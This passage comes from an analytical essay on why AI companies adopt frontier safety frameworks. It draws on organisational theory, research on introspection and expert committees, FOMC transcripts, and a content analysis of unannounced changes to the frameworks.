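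The models are less distinct than this makes them sound. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, complain that it is often hard to tell what Allison assumed, and that his hypotheses follow only loosely from his assumptions. They sort models of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether the several share goals, and how rational and well informed they are. The routines and bargaining models can both fall into the same category, in which several imperfectly rational people pursue conflicting goals. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the 1999 edition of Allison's later book on the crisis left some of its conceptual problems unresolved. Bendor and Hammond also point out a case that Allison's scheme makes easy to miss, in which everyone wants the same thing but still fails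 to coordinate. A company could publish a vague safety policy because its testing and security teams, though not in conflict, never shared information.

### Coalitions and ready-made solutions

Economists and organisation theorists who studied businesses reached conclusions similar to those about governments. Richard Cyert and James March argued in 1963 that "people (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". In their account, as Gibbons (2019) explains in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, a firm is a coalition of people who want different things, and its leaders hold it together with side payments. Some of these are money, but many are promises about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins a working majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organisations over finance and accounting.

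A safety policy can be a concession to staff whom a company wants to keep. Suppose a company's best researchers would leave if it had no plan for dangerous models. The chief executive might agree to publish a framework to keep them, while the researchers want it because they fear the models. An observer could truthfully name either retaining staff or reducing danger as the company's motive. The difference matters if the researchers leave, because the executive then has no reason to keep the framework.

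March later helped develop a less orderly picture in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972), which drew on studies of universities, where goals are unclear, people drift in and out of decisions and nobody fully understands how the place works. Four things move through such an organisation more or less independently: problems, solutions, participants, and occasions when somebody expects a decision. Each occasion is a "garbage can" into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A solution need not begin with a problem, since it is often somebody's product, "an answer actively looking for a question".

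In Cohen and colleagues' computer simulation, a decision takes as much effort as the problems attached to it require. In one version, each problem needs 2.2 units of effort, and all ten participants together supply 3.3 useful units per period. A decision with three problems attached therefore takes two periods even if everyone works on nothing else, while one with no problems attached takes no effort. Participants turn to whichever decision is closest to completion, and no problem outranks another unless the organisation's structure gives it priority. So an organisation can settle a question because people happened to have time for it and the difficult problems had moved to other decisions. Cohen and colleagues claim only that this describes part of what almost any organisation does.

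### Why at least twelve developers adopted safety frameworks

Many of the companies that Bengio and colleagues counted had publicly promised to write a framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which required each to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later.

Imitation is another possible explanation. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell 2000, a reprint of a 1983 article) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field increasingly alike. *Coercive* pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. *Mimetic* pressure leads organisations that are unsure what to do to copy one that seems successful. *Normative* pressure comes from professionals who learned the same standards and carry them from job to job.

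Each account makes a prediction about when companies would publish:

| Account | Why did developers adopt frameworks? | When should they have published? |
|---|---|---|
| One actor controlling its own risks | To handle dangerous models | When each firm's own models became dangerous |
| One actor managing governments | To keep a promise or head off a law | Near official deadlines |
| Routines | Policy staff produce documents when one is due | Near official deadlines |
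| Bargaining | One faction won, or several compromised | After power shifted inside each firm |
| Coalition | Leaders needed to keep certain supporters | When those supporters might have left |
| Garbage can | A ready template suited an occasion that needed one | After the template existed, when an occasion arose |
| Imitation | Leading firms already had one | Soon after the firms they watch |

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that twelve companies published frameworks "following" the summit, but the pledge made there cannot explain why these three started. The Korean company Naver and the American start-up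 Magic followed in the summer of 2024. The other seven published in early 2025, six of them, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, between 3 February and the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February.

That cluster is strong evidence about timing. Of the nine frameworks published after Seoul, six came out in the last eight days before the next summit. Those days were only 3% of the period between the two summits, so if the publishers had picked days at random, about a quarter of one framework would have come out in them on average. Nothing suggests that the models of six companies in three countries became dangerous in the same week, so the companies' own risks probably did not determine when they published.

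The deadline does not explain why they agreed to it. A company that wanted to control its risks and one that wanted to please a government would both have signed, and both might have left the paperwork until the last week. The routines model predicts the same delay. To tell these explanations apart, an observer would need to know when each company began work, or whether it used the framework for any decision before February. The list of signatories helps a little. All twelve publishers had signed the pledge, but eight other signatories were not among them, so signing was not enough to make a company publish.

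The dates fit imitation among the early companies, since OpenAI followed Anthropic by three months and Google DeepMind followed OpenAI by five, but they also fit a common cause. All three companies were building more capable models and facing the same questions from governments, so each might have written a framework even if the others had not. Imitation better explains the form of the later documents. Signatories of the Seoul pledge committed to the kind of policy that the leading developers already had, so companies that never consciously copied Anthropic may have copied it through a government text.

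The garbage can model fits this sequence well. ARC Evals, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models and is now called METR, was promoting "responsible scaling policies" by September 2023. Eight months later, the governments hosting the Seoul summit needed something for companies to promise, and the template was available. Legislators then used it again. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice must give regulators a framework, and California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one. Yet they also conclude that these documents are better suited to a company's internal work on risk than to outside accountability. We would expect such a mismatch if people kept attaching an existing solution to new problems. But a well-designed policy would also predate its later uses, so the order of events alone does not show that nobody considered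 whether the policy suited those uses.

Dates are a poor test of the bargaining and coalition accounts, because a policy can follow a shift in power without being caused by it. In October 2023, OpenAI announced that a new team was writing its framework. The framework appeared on 18 December, a month after the board dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. The crisis therefore did not start the work, though it may have changed the text or sped up its release. Only an internal record could show whether it did.

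All twelve companies published their safety policies before the European Code appeared in July 2025 and California's governor signed SB-53 that September, so neither could have compelled them to publish. Companies could have acted in anticipation of legal requirements, which were easy to foresee by February 2025 because the European Union had already passed its AI Act. Anticipation is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's policy in 2023. Before these laws, keeping a policy was some evidence that the company still wanted it. It is now weaker evidence, because SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, so a company would keep its framework even if it had lost every other reason to have one.

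### Bootleggers and Baptists in the calls for a slower pace

The motives discussed so far have been rival explanations of one company's decision. Opposed motives can also lead different groups to support the same rule, as the economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983. In parts of the American South that banned Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from it because legal shops closed for the day. Yandle argued that regulations last when they have both kinds of supporter, because the "Baptists" give the rule a public purpose that politicians can defend, and the "bootleggers" have money at stake and keep pressing for it.

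A real rule may also contain a part that only one of the groups needs. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (Ackerman and Hassler, 1981) describes how environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal from the eastern United States both backed rules that pushed new power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. A limit on emissions would have served clean air, and many stations could have met it cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the West. Making stations install scrubbers whatever they burned removed western coal's advantage. The desire for clean air explains why there was a rule, but the eastern producers' interest explains much better why the rule favoured scrubbers.

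In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, posted "Dario is right". A few days earlier, according to Reuters, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules.

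Critics have long charged that such appeals protect the leading companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and of damaging start-ups. Regulation could plausibly protect large companies, because they can spread the cost of audits and lawyers over billions of dollars of revenue and a new competitor can't. An agreement on the pace of development could help them more, because it could preserve the current ranking and reduce what the leaders spend on racing one another.

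Amodei replied that month that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense for the company. He added that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller firms from SB-53. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups with paperwork, since the law binds Anthropic and exempts start-ups. It is a weaker answer to concerns about pacing, because the firms with most to lose from an agreement on speed are well-funded developers just behind the leaders, and an exemption for small companies would not help them.

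Which companies support pacing tells us little about their motives. If pacing protects leaders, companies that are behind should oppose it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which has been trying to catch up, did suggest that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. But Musk endorsed pacing, although his company was also behind Anthropic and OpenAI on the main model rankings. Both facts fit either explanation, because there are so few companies and endorsing pacing required no sacrifice.

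The companies' willingness to act alone is slightly more informative. Admitting outside evaluators exposes a developer to embarrassment, and a company interested only in holding back rivals had no need to go first. But outside evaluation does not by itself slow development. Anthropic left slowing down, the greater sacrifice, to joint action. A sincere company would do this for fear that less careful rivals would overtake it, but a self-interested one would also do it, to keep its lead.

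Better evidence would come from the details of a proposal:

- *Whom it restrains.* A limit on models more capable than any that exist would let others catch up, which costs the leaders their advantage. A barrier to reaching the level that the leaders have already passed would protect them.
- *Whether it has a scrubber.* This would be a requirement that adds to competitors' costs and does little for safety, such as an expensive licence for models far behind the frontier.
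- *What happens when the advantage goes.* Legislators might amend a bill so that it still reduces the danger but no longer favours the leaders, or a company might fall behind. Someone who supported the rule for its public purpose should still support it.

The last of these is the most useful because it can separate the two motives when they coexist within one company. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists were different people, but an AI company may employ both, and one executive may be both, sincerely afraid of the technology and aware that a slower race would benefit the firm. An outsider can then hope to learn which of the two motives was a necessary reason for the call.

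### From "they benefit" to "that is why"

People who say pacing is meant to protect incumbents usually base this on what incumbents would gain from it. This is the rational-actor inference, which treats what an act achieves as its goal. A company's gain is weaker evidence of its motive the more likely that gain would have been if the company had acted for another reason.

Suppose an observer initially thinks a leading company is equally likely to be motivated by protecting its position or by fear of the technology. If the motive is protection, the company's proposal will almost certainly benefit it, say 95% of the time. But most ways of slowing a race ease the pressure on the companies in front, so a proposal made from fear might benefit the company 80% of the time. The benefit is then only 95/80, or about 1.2, times as likely if the motive is protection as it is if the motive is fear. This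 is the *likelihood ratio*. Seeing that the proposal benefits the company therefore raises the observer's confidence in the self-interested motive from 50% to 54%.

Suppose the proposal includes the unnecessary licence for weak models. A company protecting its position might include this half the time, and a frightened one only 10% of the time, perhaps through careless drafting. The licence is then five times as likely to come from a company protecting its position, so the same observer's estimate that this is the motive rises from 50% to 83%. The percentages are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on their exact values. A benefit to the company is good evidence of motive if the policy could have served its public purpose as well without it, but not if nearly any sincere version of the policy would have produced it.

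For a benefit to count as a motive, the people who made the decision must also have expected it. Companies that already have safety frameworks now have a head start in complying with SB-53, but that was a reason for Anthropic's decision in 2023 only if someone at Anthropic foresaw a law of that kind. Likewise, a policy's high cost shows sincerity only if the people who adopted it knew it would be expensive.

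Motives are also hard to infer from the policies a company still has. Frontier developers depend on investors and cloud providers who expect a return, so they will tend to drop policies that lose money. After a few years, most of the remaining policies will be profitable or at least harmless to profits, including any that companies first adopted out of fear. An observer who surveys only those policies will find a benefit behind nearly all of them. To learn about motives, the observer would also have to look at the policies that companies abandoned, and at how much each was costing when the company dropped it.

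## How a published reason is produced

A company's gain from a policy is weak evidence of why it adopted the policy. Asking the people who voted for it can also mislead an observer, even if nobody lies. A member may misjudge her own reasons, and members may play down their disagreements because a committee of experts looks more competent when its members seem to agree. The staff who write the announcement then rely on whatever information has reached them.

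### How well members know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers suggested that position had affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

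In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Although the students could recall nearly all the pairs, they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some words, far more students reported an influence than had probably been influenced.

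Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as a stranger would, by looking for a plausible cause. They cite experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which people became less likely to help someone in distress as the number of witnesses grew. Participants insisted that the other witnesses had not influenced them, and people who only read a description of the experiments also predicted no effect. On this theory, people report their reasons correctly when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible. A general counsel who votes against a release the day after a publisher threatens to sue will probably name the threat as her reason, and be right. She is less likely to notice that she was tired, or that the most persuasive speaker came last.

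One weakness of these studies is that Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They admit this, but add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Another weakness is that position may not have caused the choice of stockings. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right, comparing them along the way. Position would then have determined only which pair they saw last, and they would have chosen by comparing. A shopper who said that the last pair seemed better made could have been giving her actual reason, even though her belief about the stockings was false, as Othello's belief about Desdemona was.

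*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further on philosophical grounds, arguing that researchers have confused a person's decision-making process with the psychological causes of that process, and that introspection concerns only the process. A committee member can know which consideration she acted on without knowing everything that made it persuasive. The stocking study is therefore better evidence that people don't know these causes than that they don't know which reasons they acted on.

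More recent experiments suggest that people know a good deal about how they weigh several considerations in a choice. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlations in two studies were 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match, and the average for choices between films was 0.57. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

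Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an outsider, who was paid for accuracy. The outsiders' average correlations were lower, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers therefore seem to have known something that their behaviour did not reveal. This surprised decision scientists, 147 of whom had predicted, on average, a correlation of only 0.44 for the homes.

A safety committee working through a memo that lists the risks of a release is making a choice more like comparing homes than picking stockings. But the participants who compared homes knew in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and they reported their reasons immediately afterwards to researchers who had no stake in the answer. An executive who explains a vote a year later has none of these advantages. The participants' accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and their ratings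 of their own self-insight did not predict it, so a committee member's confidence in her account is little help in judging whether it is accurate.

### Explanations for choices people never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed at once in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including everyone who later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants noticed slightly more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not significantly more often when the two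 faces were very dissimilar.

Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had, such as the dark hair of a woman they had passed over for a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the explanations of real choices. Psychologists call this *confabulation*, in which a speaker who doesn't know the real answer gives one anyway, without intending to deceive.

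Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. They ran a computer version with eight swaps per person. In the first experiment, with colour photographs, 41 participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs, and they identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at those swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised. Ten participants never objected. Nine of these said they had taken the swaps to be part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them.

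Participants' silence about swaps they noticed explains less of Johansson's original result than these numbers suggest. When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, which are closer to Johansson's materials, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Some may also have worked out afterwards which pictures must have changed, rather than noticing at the time. Vogel found in a thesis on choice blindness that people still miss false feedback even when told to look for it. Probably some of Johansson's participants missed the swaps, while others noticed but were too polite to say so.

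An executive may give the official reason whether or not he believes it, and a listener would hear the same answer either way. Suppose a journalist asks the head of product at the invented company why he voted to withhold the model. He may answer "misuse" because he has read the announcement so often that he now believes it, or because he remembers his worry about rivals but sees no point in contradicting his employer.

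There is some evidence that people's attitudes can drift towards a choice others attribute to them. In a Singaporean replication of the face experiment, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants came to prefer the faces they had supposedly chosen. The change lasted minutes, but not days or weeks. However, a company repeats its official reason for much longer than an experiment lasts, so the effect on an executive could last longer.

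The way people are questioned matters too. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the face experiment but had an expert interviewer help participants describe how they had made some of their choices. Participants detected the swap 80% of the time when they had this help. A patient interviewer who speaks to a committee member soon after a vote may therefore learn reasons that a press conference or memoir would not reveal.

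### Why experts present a united front

Even members who know their own reasons may prefer not to publish them. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a committee whose members want both to make a good decision and to seem well informed. In the model, they hide disagreement, and their concern for reputation can also change what they decide.

In this invented example, two members must decide whether to withhold a model that their company would normally release. The model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. Withholding it is worth 8 if it is dangerous and −12 if it is safe, compared with 0 for releasing it. Withholding it is worth −2 on average, so without more information they would release it.

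Each member studies the evidence and forms an opinion. A competent member is always right, while an incompetent one is right half the time. Each has a 50% chance of being competent, and neither knows which kind they are. The two members share their opinions honestly before they decide. This gives three possible situations:

| The two opinions | How often | Chance the model is dangerous | Value of withholding | Chance that each member is competent |
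|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dangerous" | 31% | 90% | 6 | 60% |
| One of each | 38% | 50% | −2 | 33% |
| Both "safe" | 31% | 10% | −10 | 60% |

The problem comes from the last column. Two competent members would always agree, so if two members disagree, at least one must be incompetent. The public never finds out whether the model was dangerous, so it cannot tell who is incompetent and thinks less of both.

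A committee that cared only about the decision would withhold the model if both members thought it dangerous, and release it otherwise. An outsider who saw the company withhold the model would then know that the members had agreed, and would give each a 60% chance of being competent. After a release, the outsider would put that chance at about 45%, because the members could have either agreed that the model was safe or disagreed.

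Members who disagree are therefore tempted to withhold the model, which lowers expected value by 2 but makes both of them look better. If they care enough about their reputations, they will sometimes withhold it even when their combined information favors release. The public can anticipate this, so members will do it in fewer than half of all splits. If they did it in half, the two decisions would look equally impressive, and withholding would not help their reputations. Visser and Swank's general result is that concern for reputation makes the unconventional decision more attractive. For a company that usually releases its models, an expensive act of caution can therefore come partly from a wish to look sure.

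Suppose a reporter asks the two members whether they agreed. If they admit to a split, the public's estimate of each falls to 33%, which is worse than the estimate after either decision. Both members, including the one who lost the argument, are therefore better off saying that they agreed, and no one has to enforce this. But since split and united committees give the same answer, the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 (the measure used earlier for a company's gain from a policy) and adds nothing to what the decision already revealed.

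The members should keep their disagreement private only while the truth stays hidden. If the model later turned out to be dangerous, people who learned of the split would give the member who had called it dangerous a 67% chance of being competent, and would know that the other was incompetent. The member who had been right would then have a good reason to disclose the split. We should therefore expect more candour about old disagreements after events have proved somebody right, mostly from the people who were right.

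The model also assumes that competent members want the same thing. The invented company's general counsel and head of product have different concerns, so a disagreement between them need not make either look incompetent. But Visser and Swank find that members who care about their reputations will distort what they tell one another, and vote strategically, if their preferences differ considerably from those of the member with the deciding vote. The reason a committee accepts may then rest on information that a member distorted before anyone wrote the minutes.

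Laboratory evidence only partly supports the theory. Renes and Visser (2018) had people play the committee and outside evaluators judge their ability. They found limited evidence that members consciously form a united front. When members could not make statements to the evaluators, the evaluations became less accurate overall and the committees' decisions became worse. If everyone had hidden disagreement, the statements would have been useless to the evaluators. People seem to be somewhat more candid than the model predicts, at least when their careers are not at stake.

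A committee may also conceal disagreement for other people's sake. Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes the philosopher John Beatty, who describes expert committees that "jointly accept" a report and so withhold how far their members differ. One paternalistic defence is that the public needs a single voice, as children supposedly do from their parents. Another is that open quarrels would threaten the members' standing as experts. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman from OpenAI in November 2023 also gave one collective explanation, without each director's own reasons. We would expect a short joint statement like this from a united board, but also from one that agreed on little except the dismissal.

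### What the Federal Reserve's transcripts changed

Publishing the whole discussion may not solve the problem, because committee members would know that outsiders were going to read it. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) extends the reputation model to this case and predicts that members will hold a private meeting before the official one. They can share their opinions and settle the decision in private, then perform their agreement for the record. Much of the paper is a case study of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States.

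The FOMC also offers something close to an experiment, because researchers can compare how members spoke before and after they learned that outsiders would read their words. The staff taped meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that the staff had kept typed transcripts going back to 1976. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after a delay of about five years.

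The earlier transcripts show that public votes can hide most of a committee's dissent. The economist Ellen Meade (2005), in *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus*, found that under Greenspan, members formally voted against the decision about 7.5% of the time but voiced disagreement in discussion about 30% of the time.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, then tested whether publication had changed the discussion. They read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each speaker agreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with him after 1993. This fits the theory, but Greenspan's growing authority during the 1990s could also explain it, as could a long economic expansion that may have left less to argue about.

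*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) addresses this problem by comparing newer members with more experienced ones. Newcomers have more to gain or lose from publication, because outsiders do not yet know how able they are. If the economy or Greenspan's prestige had changed how everyone spoke, both groups should have changed together. A larger change among newcomers would point to concern for reputation. To measure the change, the researchers used an algorithm that groups words that tend to appear together into topics, then tracked how many topics each member covered and how closely those topics matched the chairman's.

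Their results suggest that publication made newcomers better prepared but also more conformist. Members first discuss the state of the economy, for which they can prepare. After 1993, newcomers covered more topics in this part and cited more figures. Members then debate what to do about interest rates. In this part, newcomers covered fewer topics after 1993, kept closer to Greenspan's, and took less part in the back-and-forth.

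Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by measuring influence, meaning how far other members later took up the topics a speaker had raised. The newcomers' influence rose after 1993, and the researchers conclude that the gain from preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants good discussion, though influence over what colleagues talk about is only an indirect sign of better decisions. It helps less with inferring operative reasons, because better research improves a speaker's justification without revealing what motivated her.

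Publication also makes silence harder to interpret. Suppose that 30% of members disagree with a proposal, and that in private 80% of those who disagree will say so. If a member raises no objection, the chance that she secretly disagrees is about 8%. If publication cuts the share who speak up to 40%, that chance rises to about 20%. These percentages are invented, but silence becomes weaker evidence of agreement whenever publication makes members who disagree less likely to object.

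Staff at an AI company who expect a lawsuit to expose their emails are in much the same position as the FOMC after 1993. They may document their decisions more carefully and raise their doubts by phone instead. An internal record is most revealing when the people who wrote it did not expect outsiders to read it.

### What organisations leave out

The announcement itself comes from an organisation with its own habits about what to mention. Three well-known accounts of those habits predict different omissions.

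In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan described *decoupling*, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as the mark of a proper organisation, whether or not they help with the work. The structures bring legitimacy, but following them strictly could interfere with the work. So managers keep the structures visible, let people work in whatever way they find practical, and avoid checking too closely whether the two match. They observed that goals become vague or categorical as a result. A hospital's goal, for example, becomes treating patients, which is easier to guarantee than curing them.

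On this account, a decoupled safety policy is most likely to leave out results. It would describe its committees, officers and procedures at length but omit how often the committee had stopped a release or how many staff had missed a required test. The study of voluntary commitments that Bengio and colleagues cite fits this fairly well, since companies did best at marking AI-generated content, which outsiders can see, and worst at securing model weights, which outsiders mostly cannot see. But securing weights is also difficult and expensive, so a company that was trying hard could have produced the same pattern. A new policy may also omit results because it has none yet.

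In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), Nils Brunsson starts from the fact that organisations face conflicting demands. A city council may have to please residents who want less traffic and shopkeepers who want more parking. Brunsson distinguishes what an organisation says, what it decides and what it does, and argues that it can offer each to a different audience. The council might give a speech about clean air to the residents and build a car park for the shopkeepers. He calls this *organised hypocrisy*, though no individual need be a hypocrite, because different people may give the speech and build the car park.

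Decoupling allows talk and action to differ, but Brunsson thinks that one can also replace the other. A strong statement satisfies some of the people who were demanding action, which makes the action less urgent. If so, a company's announcement should leave out whatever it is currently doing for people who want the opposite, and the statement should be strongest when that activity conflicts with it most. An observer could check whether a company that has just promised more caution is also shortening its tests or moving staff from safety to products. A single case would not prove much, since large companies are always doing several things at once, but repeated promises accompanied by such cuts would be harder to explain another way.

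In both accounts, somebody in the organisation could have supplied the missing fact. Diane Vaughan showed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the people at the top may not know it. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built its booster rockets, warned that cold could stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them after a conference call with NASA staff. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval the next morning had not heard about the argument. The managers below them considered it settled at their level, and NASA's procedures did not clearly require them to report it.

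Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, in which an organisation's divisions, rules and reporting channels keep people from knowing what their colleagues know. Specialists understand things that their managers cannot easily judge, and each level of management shortens what it receives from the level below. Caveats are usually cut first. If each of four successive summaries has a 70% chance of keeping a caveat, the chance that the final summary includes it is 24%. The facts left out are therefore likely to be technical, uncertain and known mainly to junior staff. They need not be embarrassing, and some would have strengthened the company's case.

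The invented company, whose model sometimes repeats private medical details, illustrates how these accounts differ. Suppose an engineer noticed the problem and reported it to her team leader, who filed it with 200 other faults. The company would then omit the strongest argument for its own policy, because nobody who worked on the announcement knew about the problem. Structural secrecy would explain this omission better than decoupling or organised hypocrisy, neither of which gives the company a motive to leave out such a useful argument. If the press office had known and kept quiet to avoid a scandal, structural secrecy would be the wrong explanation.

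The published text would be the same in both cases. AI developers have sometimes left changes to their safety frameworks out of the accompanying announcements. An outsider who notices such an omission can't tell why it happened without knowing who had the information and when, which usually takes a dated message or someone's testimony.

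## What policy texts and their revisions reveal

One omission from an announcement may be an oversight. To learn whether companies regularly leave things out, an outsider has to compare whole documents, commitment by commitment, using rules that someone else could follow. Researchers call this *content analysis*. It needs no leaks or lawsuits, because the companies publish the texts, but it cannot show what people said in meetings.

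### How to turn a document into data

A researcher first chooses whether to count changes to a safety policy by section or by individual commitment, and the choice affects the result. Suppose the invented company rewrites a section containing five commitments and announces only that it has "revised its testing rules". A researcher counting sections would find one change, which the company mentioned, while one counting commitments would find five, none of which the announcement identifies.

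The researcher then writes a *codebook*, a set of rules for sorting the units, which has to cover awkward cases in advance. Changing "we will pause training" to "we may pause training" weakens the company's promise, but moving the sentence to another page doesn't change it. The codebook also needs a rule for edits that tighten a promise in one respect and loosen it in another.

Coders apply the rules to every unit. Ideally, at least two people do this without seeing each other's answers, and the researcher measures how well they agree. The raw percentage is misleading, because coders sometimes agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure, corrects for this:

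α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Klaus Krippendorff considers values below 0.667 too low even for tentative conclusions. Correcting for chance can lower the score considerably. Suppose two coders each class 93% of edits as important and disagree on 7% of all edits. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would have disagreed on about 13% of edits (2 × 0.93 × 0.07). Alpha is therefore only 1 − 7/13, or about 0.46, although the coders agreed on 93% of the edits.

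### How much of a revision companies announce

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) uses this method to examine how much of a revision a reader could learn about from the company's own account of it. Zhu collected the safety frameworks of twelve developers, seven of which had issued more than one labelled version, and traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven.

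A *material change* is an edit that alters what a published commitment requires, of whom, or when. Zhu's codebook has six categories of material change, such as a change to the threshold that triggers a duty or to the consequence of a test result. Under its rule for lists, if a company promises to test for dangers "including" cyberattacks and later deletes cyberattacks, the change is material. The same deletion is not material if the original wording was "for example", because the general promise still stands.

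For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's account alone. The account might be a changelog, an announcement or a *redline*, which is a copy of the text with every edit marked. A change counts as announced if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. It counts as partially announced if the account points to the commitment, or to the class it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the account does not identify, and it has two forms:

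strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which leaves eight pairs with a rate. They contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate is therefore 252/392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118/392, or 30%.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
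|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision, so it does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

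The revision with the most material changes was Anthropic's version 3.0 of February 2026. Of its 60 changes to existing commitments, 56 weakened them. Anthropic's account of the revision was more than 14,000 words long and explained at length why the company was loosening commitments it had made on its own. Yet it did not mention 58 of the 86 material changes on the strict reading, or 27 on the lenient one. For example, it left out that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published redlines of five other revisions, but not of this one.

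The eight revisions suggest that length does little to make an account complete. The strict rate fell somewhat more consistently with the number of items in the account (a rank correlation of −0.58) than with its length in words (−0.24). Zhu illustrates this with Microsoft, whose six items covered 21 changes at a strict rate of 86%, and OpenAI, whose twelve items covered 42 changes at 57%. But both companies published two items for every seven changes, so the number of items per change cannot explain the difference between them. The content of the items probably matters more than their number.

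### How firm the figures are

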